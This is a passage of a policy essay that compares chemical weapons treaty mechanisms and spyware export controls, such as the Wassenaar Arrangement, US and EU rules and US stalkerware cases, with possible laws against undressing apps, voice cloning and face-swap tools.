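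These explanations are most convincing together. The great powers had little need for gas, stigma made it embarrassing to keep, and inspections gave them some assurance that others were giving it up too. The ban failed in Syria, which had a use for gas, less reputation to lose and a lot to hide from inspectors.

### Poison gas compared with copied software

An ink factory uses up its thiodiglycol and has to buy more, and the records of those purchases have to add up. A file of model weights is never used up, and a person who gives it away still has it. A hosting site's records therefore can't reveal a shortfall like the two missing tonnes, and a regulator can't use them to find out how many copies exist. Inspectors could watch workers cut up 42 bombs and know that those bombs were gone, but someone who deletes a model in front of an official may have another copy on a memory stick.

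Chemicals are also hard to turn into weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and a great deal of money, killed more than a dozen people by releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but few groups have managed anything like it. Much of the ban's effectiveness comes from this difficulty, which doesn't apply to image editors because people can install them without special expertise.

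The parties to the convention are governments, which other members can pressure through diplomacy, damage to their reputations and the suspension of their votes. These measures would not deter private individuals, whom the treaty reaches only through national law. Australia's act, for example, requires companies to keep records and allows national and international inspections (Australian Government, 2014). Some countries have been slow to pass such laws. Of the 24 states in a UN conference on the Middle East, OPCW counted 14 with comprehensive legislation, five with partial legislation and five with none, including two that have not joined the treaty. A world treaty against undressing tools would face the same delay. It would also depend on national criminal law far more than the chemical ban does, because nearly all the offenders are private individuals.

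The two cases differ most in how easily they can be inspected. The OPCW can cover its field with a few hundred visits a year because chemical plants are large and stay where they are, whereas undressing software runs on millions of home computers. Coe and Vaynman's condition fails for this software because of privacy rather than war. A search thorough enough to find an altered image model on a laptop would also expose its owner's letters, photographs and medical records, so m is far greater than n for nearly everyone.

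The condition holds much better for companies that run image editors as a service. A regulator can test an editor on consenting volunteers' photographs without seeing the weights, the training data or any customer's pictures. Such a test reveals less about the company than an OPCW visit reveals about an ink factory. Chemical law also suggests a size threshold for reporting. A service with more than a set number of users could declare each year what its tool is for, what safeguards it has and how often they failed. A student's experiment would fall below the threshold, as the workshop with 600 kilograms does under chemical law.

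### What lawmakers can borrow

The treaty's definition based on purpose is the part that transfers best to AI. A list of banned image models would be out of date within weeks, just as the treaty's schedules did not include Novichok or epibatidine. The EU avoids this problem by banning systems intended for making intimate images without consent. But the treaty treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it has a permitted purpose, whereas an image generator is lawful in the EU unless it fails one of the tests. Applying the treaty's default to every tool that can draw a body would require the developers of thousands of harmless programs to show a permitted purpose. The default is better suited to tools built specifically to make such images, because they have few legitimate uses.

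The condition on types and quantities is also worth copying. It lets an authority compare what a seller says with what he has. A virtual fitting room needs to draw coats and shirts but has no reason to draw genitals. If it does so on request and advertises mostly on pornographic sites, its features and advertising don't fit the purpose its owner declares. This mismatch is easier to prove than intent, and the condition gives an honest shop a clear way to comply.

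The stigma attached to chemical weapons only partly carries over to generative AI. The taboo Price describes shames the government that uses gas, while a fake nude too often shames the woman it depicts and wins its maker praise in a forum. Anonymous users have little reputation to lose, but suppliers often have one to protect. After journalists and investigators showed that Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for its gas, the chemical industry wanted to distance itself from the trade, and its associations came to support the convention and its inspections. Civitai's payment companies behaved similarly when they refused to be associated with models of real people. Card networks, app stores, cloud companies and model hosts can all be embarrassed in this way, more so under a clear legal ban, because nobody can then call undressing software just another photo tool.

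The owner of an undressing site who already hides his name won't care what people think of him, so the useful part of the precedent in his case is the ban on helping. The convention forbids members to assist anyone in prohibited activity. National laws can apply the same idea to a firm that knowingly processes his payments or sells him advertising, as Dutch law eventually did to the man who sold thiodiglycol.

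## Export controls on spyware

No treaty bans spyware the way the Chemical Weapons Convention bans poison gas. Many governments buy spyware and want to keep buying it, so they have mostly tried to control who else gets it. To do that, they had to define spyware, which is hard because attackers and defenders share methods. The same difficulty arises with image editors and voice cloning.

### How an export licence works

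Spyware lets an operator secretly monitor, and sometimes control, someone's phone or computer remotely. The operator usually gets in by using code called an exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in the device's software, and can then read messages, track the owner's movements or switch on the microphone. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group says it sells only to government agencies to fight crime and terrorism. According to *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), someone used Pegasus to hack Stelios Kouloglou while he sat on the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into the spyware. Attackers have targeted at least 10 members of the parliament and 18 EU officials with commercial spyware.

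Under export controls, a government lists items by technical description, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item abroad. Officials check the buyer before granting one. Suppose an Italian company wants to sell a phone-hacking system to an interior ministry in Asia. Its application states the product, quantity, value, purchaser, end user and intended use. Officials may refuse because the ministry spies on journalists, or they may approve the sale and limit what the ministry can do with the system. If the company sells without a licence, prosecutors can charge it. The control does not stop the company from making the system or selling it to the Italian police.

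The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia and almost all EU members, keeps a common list of weapons and dual-use items. Members change the list by consensus, and each applies it through its own law. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bromley and Maletta (2025) identified 43 spyware companies in 18 countries, with 25 of them in Israel, Italy and India. Israel is not a member but applies the arrangement's dual-use list.

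### What "intrusion software" meant in 2013

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, campaigners showed that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments in the region. In response, Britain and France persuaded the other members to add "intrusion software" to the list in December 2013, as Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, recounts. A program counts as intrusion software if

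(A or B) and (C or D)

A means that the software's makers designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, and B means that they designed or modified it to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. C means that the software extracts data from the device or alters data on it. D means that the software changes another program's normal execution path so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

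The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. According to slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement, this was because every copy is different and any infected device could be an export violation. If intrusion software had been controlled, a tourist might have broken the law by flying abroad with an infected phone. In the example, the ministry's supplier would need a licence for the operator's console, but nobody would need one for the code on a victim's phone.

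### Why security researchers objected

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that changing the execution path of a running program is an ordinary technique, which they compared to a carpenter's saws and hammers. Engineers do this with Microsoft's Detours library to monitor a program or patch a security hole. BlackICE, an early firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path. The definition exempted a few kinds of tool by name, such as debuggers, but defenders use many others.

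The control on technology was worse for security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to show the company how an attack would work, often by sending a tool that generates the attack. The 2013 text controlled such tools, so it could slow the repair of the flaws that spyware depends on.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which they defined as software that sends out data it did not create and does so without informed permission from the data's creator or the device's user or administrator. This definition would exclude firewalls but cover nearly all spyware, because spyware is of little use to a government unless it sends data back.

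The proposal's weakness is that people often tap "allow" without reading. Bratus and colleagues were confident that it would not restrict phone apps and web advertising, because users approve what apps can access. But a strict official could have decided that this permission was not "informed" and classed a good part of the advertising industry as surveillance. Permission is still a better test than technique, because the lack of permission is what makes spyware abusive.

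### The US rule withdrawn and rewritten

The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in the Federal Register notice *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015). Companies would need a licence to export covered products anywhere but Canada, with almost no exemptions. The proposal covered products for penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. Officials would by default refuse licences for products with rootkit capabilities (hiding an intruder's presence) or zero-day capabilities (using flaws the software's maker doesn't know about). They could also ask to see source code.

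American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so under the proposed rule, explaining an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office could have required a licence. The proposal drew almost 300 comments, many of them hostile. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

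The department dropped the proposal. In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, promised to seek removal of the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar list, but the other members would not even agree to narrower wording that year. In December 2017 they accepted three changes:

- The control on hardware and software now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than to anything that operates or communicates with it.
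- The control on technology exempts exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents.
- Software that only delivers updates authorised by the system's owner is exempt.

The definition of intrusion software stayed the same, although Microsoft had called it the control's primary challenge during the discussions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rewritten American rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), as an interim version in October 2021. It took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. A new exception lets companies send these items to most countries without a licence, but excludes a few heavily restricted countries altogether. Sales to the governments of a longer list of countries, or to people acting for them, generally still need a licence. Sales to private buyers in some of those countries need one too,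 but banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies can mostly buy without one.

The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorisation. A security firm can export its testing software without a licence to a company that wants to test its own network, but it needs one to export the same software to a private detective who wants to get into a husband's laptop. The American test is much like the one Bratus and colleagues proposed.

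Only 12 comments came in this time, according to the final rule published in May 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). The rule also closed a loophole that would have let an exporter add encryption to a hacking tool and ship it under an older exception for encryption products, which had no conditions on unauthorised use.

The department expected the controls to add 170 licence applications a year and cost $2,520 in paperwork. One commenter called that a gross underestimate. The cost estimate assumes about half an hour per form at $30 an hour and leaves out the cost of lawyers who decide whether a company needs the form. But even if the true cost is a thousand times higher, it is small for an industry with billions of dollars in exports.

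### The EU's dual-use regulation

The Wassenaar list covers only products that meet set technical standards. Bromley and Maletta cite reports of companies supplying digital forensics tools, which extract data from phones and computers, without needing a licence because the tools did not meet those standards. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports addresses this gap by adding a duty for unlisted items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons", as quoted in Cassidy Levy Kent's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Exporters*. An exporter who is aware that a buyer intends such an item for internal repression or serious human rights violations must notify the authorities, who can then require a licence.

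If a seller's duty depends on what it is aware of, it has a reason not to investigate its buyers. In October 2024 the European Commission published guidelines on how exporters should investigate buyers, but they are not legally binding.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the licensing figures for surveillance items.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
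|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

These figures cover more than spyware. Of the 320 applications in 2024, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications. Companies may not apply for sales they expect officials to refuse, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that officials are lax. It is hard for outsiders to judge, because the published data list types of technology and recipient countries separately. Human Rights Watch has criticised this, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*. Britain and Switzerland publish enough detail for readers to identify licences for surveillance tools. The Commission asked the public whether the regulation is still fit for purpose in a consultation that closed on 15 October 2026.

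### Action against named companies

Licensing depends on the government of the seller's country, but the United States has also acted against foreign sellers directly. In November 2021 it put NSO Group and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations to which American companies may not export controlled goods or technology without a licence. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) describes the "presumption of denial", which means officials will normally refuse the licence. The listing cut NSO off from American suppliers and frightened its lenders, though it did not forbid anyone to buy Pegasus. A proposed sale to the American defence contractor L3Harris collapsed in 2022 after the White House objected. But in October 2025 NSO, still on the list, confirmed American investors had bought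 control of it.

In March 2023, President Biden issued an executive order barring federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that endangers American security or that foreign governments have used to abuse human rights. Agencies could still buy other commercial spyware. In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel. The White House stopped the work for a review. During the pause, WhatsApp accused Paragon's customers of targeting about 90 people, including journalists. The Trump administration let the work resume in August 2025.

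The Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator, as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. In March 2024 the US Treasury froze the American assets of Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, an associate and five companies, and barred Americans from dealing with them. It added more names to its sanctions list that September. Security researchers saw activity on Predator's servers drop and then resume, with new customers. In December 2025 the Treasury took three people off the list, saying they had shown that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa.

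WhatsApp instead sued NSO in 2019 for using its service to attack about 1,400 devices. A federal judge in California found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. That October, the judge cut the punitive part of the award to roughly $4 million but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed. The order may matter more than the money, because it would stop spyware operators from attacking through one of the most common apps on their targets' phones.

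In 2024, France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic initiative that brings together governments, companies and campaigners. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states on buying and using hacking tools. In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) argues that states should work towards a binding, enforceable framework.

The United States is now less willing to blacklist companies. In September 2026, as Techdirt reported, members of Congress had to ask the commerce secretary to blacklist Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire firm. An administration can impose blacklists and sanctions quickly because they don't require a new law, but a later administration can lift them just as easily.

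### What the market did

The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) is the best public map of the spyware trade. It connects 435 entities in 42 countries, ten times as many as the 43 manufacturers that Bromley and Maletta counted, because it also includes investors, suppliers, subsidiaries and individuals. The council's 2025 update found 31 American investors, up from 11 the year before. Some of that increase must come from better research, since many of the investments were not new. The update still shows that four years of American blacklisting had not stopped American investment in the industry.

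The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy. A blacklisted company can sell through a reseller that is not on the list, and the buyer's records may show only the reseller. Maps of the spyware market like this one do not measure how many people governments hack. There is no reliable count, so nobody can say whether export controls have reduced abuse.

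The main obstacle to controlling spyware exports is that the governments that write the rules also buy spyware. Bromley and Maletta note that most states rely entirely on private companies for these tools, and that even rich ones rely on them for some. Each government has reason to restrict the sales it dislikes and protect its own supply. NSO needs approval from Israel's defence ministry to export its products, and The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used such approvals to win diplomatic favours.

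Spyware abuse also happens at home, where export licences don't help. The Venice Commission's *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation* describes a spyware network uncovered in Greece in 2022 that involved the national intelligence service, which answers to the prime minister's office. As of October 2026, the EU still had no law specifically addressing spyware misuse.

### Bugging devices and stalkerware

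American law on private eavesdropping is much stricter. Since 1968, section 2512 of the federal criminal code has made it a crime to make, possess, sell or ship a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, if the person knows or has reason to know what the design is for. The maximum sentence is five years. Congress intended the category to be narrow. It would include a microphone hidden in a fake martini olive but not an ordinary tape recorder, even though a jealous husband can hide one under a bed.

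The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* explains that the law also bans advertising a device of this kind, or promoting *any* device for secret interception. A shop may therefore sell a tape recorder but may not advertise it as a way to secretly record a spouse.

Even a strict ban on possession makes an exception where the state is a buyer. Section 2512 exempts government officers and contractors, as well as communications companies acting in the normal course of business (FindLaw). A shop can commit a crime by selling a husband the same secret microphone that a contractor can lawfully supply to the police.

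Stalkerware brought the law back into use. It is phone spyware sold to private customers, typically abusive partners who have a few minutes alone with the victim's phone. In 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, an app that secretly recorded calls and messages, pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine. In January 2026 Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty to charges that included selling and advertising surveillance software for unlawful use. Two notable convictions in more than eleven years is few, and sellers abroad are harder to prosecute.

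The FTC has used consumer protection law against the same trade, first requiring safeguards and then imposing a ban. In 2019 it settled with Retina-X, whose apps let customers monitor a phone without the owner knowing. Retina-X could sell such apps again only if it made buyers state a legitimate purpose and the app showed an icon on the phone. In 2021 the FTC banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. Zuckerman asked the FTC to lift the order, and it refused in December 2025.

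A visible icon is a clever safeguard because it removes the secrecy an abuser pays for while leaving a parent with a working product. The statement of purpose is much weaker because an abuser can lie in it, just as a user of an undressing site can tick the consent box without having consent.

### Applying these tests to generative tools

The spyware rules use four quite different tests, and they would not work equally well on image, voice and face tools.

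| Rule | What decides whether it applies | Effect of the same test on generative tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list, 2013 | The technique in the code | Would cover nearly every good image editor |
| US exception, 2021 | The buyer, and whether the system's owner agreed | Would separate consensual copies of a face or voice from the rest |
| EU duty for unlisted items, 2021 | What the exporter is aware of | Would reward sellers who don't look at their customers |
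| Section 2512 | What the design is mainly useful for, or how the seller advertises it | Would cover undressing apps and leave general editors alone |

A definition based on "software that alters a person's body in a photograph" would repeat the 2013 mistake of naming a technique. Lawmakers can avoid another eight years of corrections if they ask at the start who uses the technique for defence, and exempt tests that the people in the pictures have agreed to.

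Section 2512 is the closest American counterpart to the British offence of supplying nudification tools, since both depend on what a product is for. Its advertising rule would be especially useful for voice cloning and face swapping, where banning the tools would do too much harm to honest users. A law could allow the sale of a voice-cloning service but punish a seller who promotes it as a way to impersonate somebody's grandson. Haotian AI's Telegram advertisements for live face swaps would break such a rule. The rule would not cover sellers who don't advertise harmful uses, so it has to be combined with a duty to check consent.

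Licensing each sale works only where there are few buyers. A spyware contract can be worth millions, and an official can spend a week on it. The ten largest undressing sites had 38 million visits in October 2026. If one visit in a thousand led to a purchase, that would be 38,000 sales a month, more than a hundred times the number of applications for surveillance items that EU authorities received in all of 2024. Officials could not check that many buyers individually, and checking them would be pointless for an undressing app because hardly any would deserve a licence. A licence makes more sense for a hospital's voice clinic or a team that tests models.

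Export controls have an even larger gap for open models. The 2021 American rule exempts published software, so a hacking tool that needs a licence when sold privately needs none once somebody posts it publicly. The exemption protects security research and free speech, but applied to image models it would exempt any undressing model whose maker gave it away. British law rightly covers making and supplying these models whether or not anybody pays.

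Undressing apps are in one respect easier to regulate than spyware, because no government needs to buy them and a ban would not deprive the police of anything. Voice cloning and face swapping do have government uses. American special forces have asked contractors for deepfake technology, and police could use a cloned voice in an undercover operation. Governments that restrict these tools will probably want an exemption for themselves, as they did with bugging devices. If they do, the law should name the agencies and purposes it exempts and require a court's permission for each use. An exemption for anyone with a government contract would let a supplier build the banned product for a government and look for other customers later.
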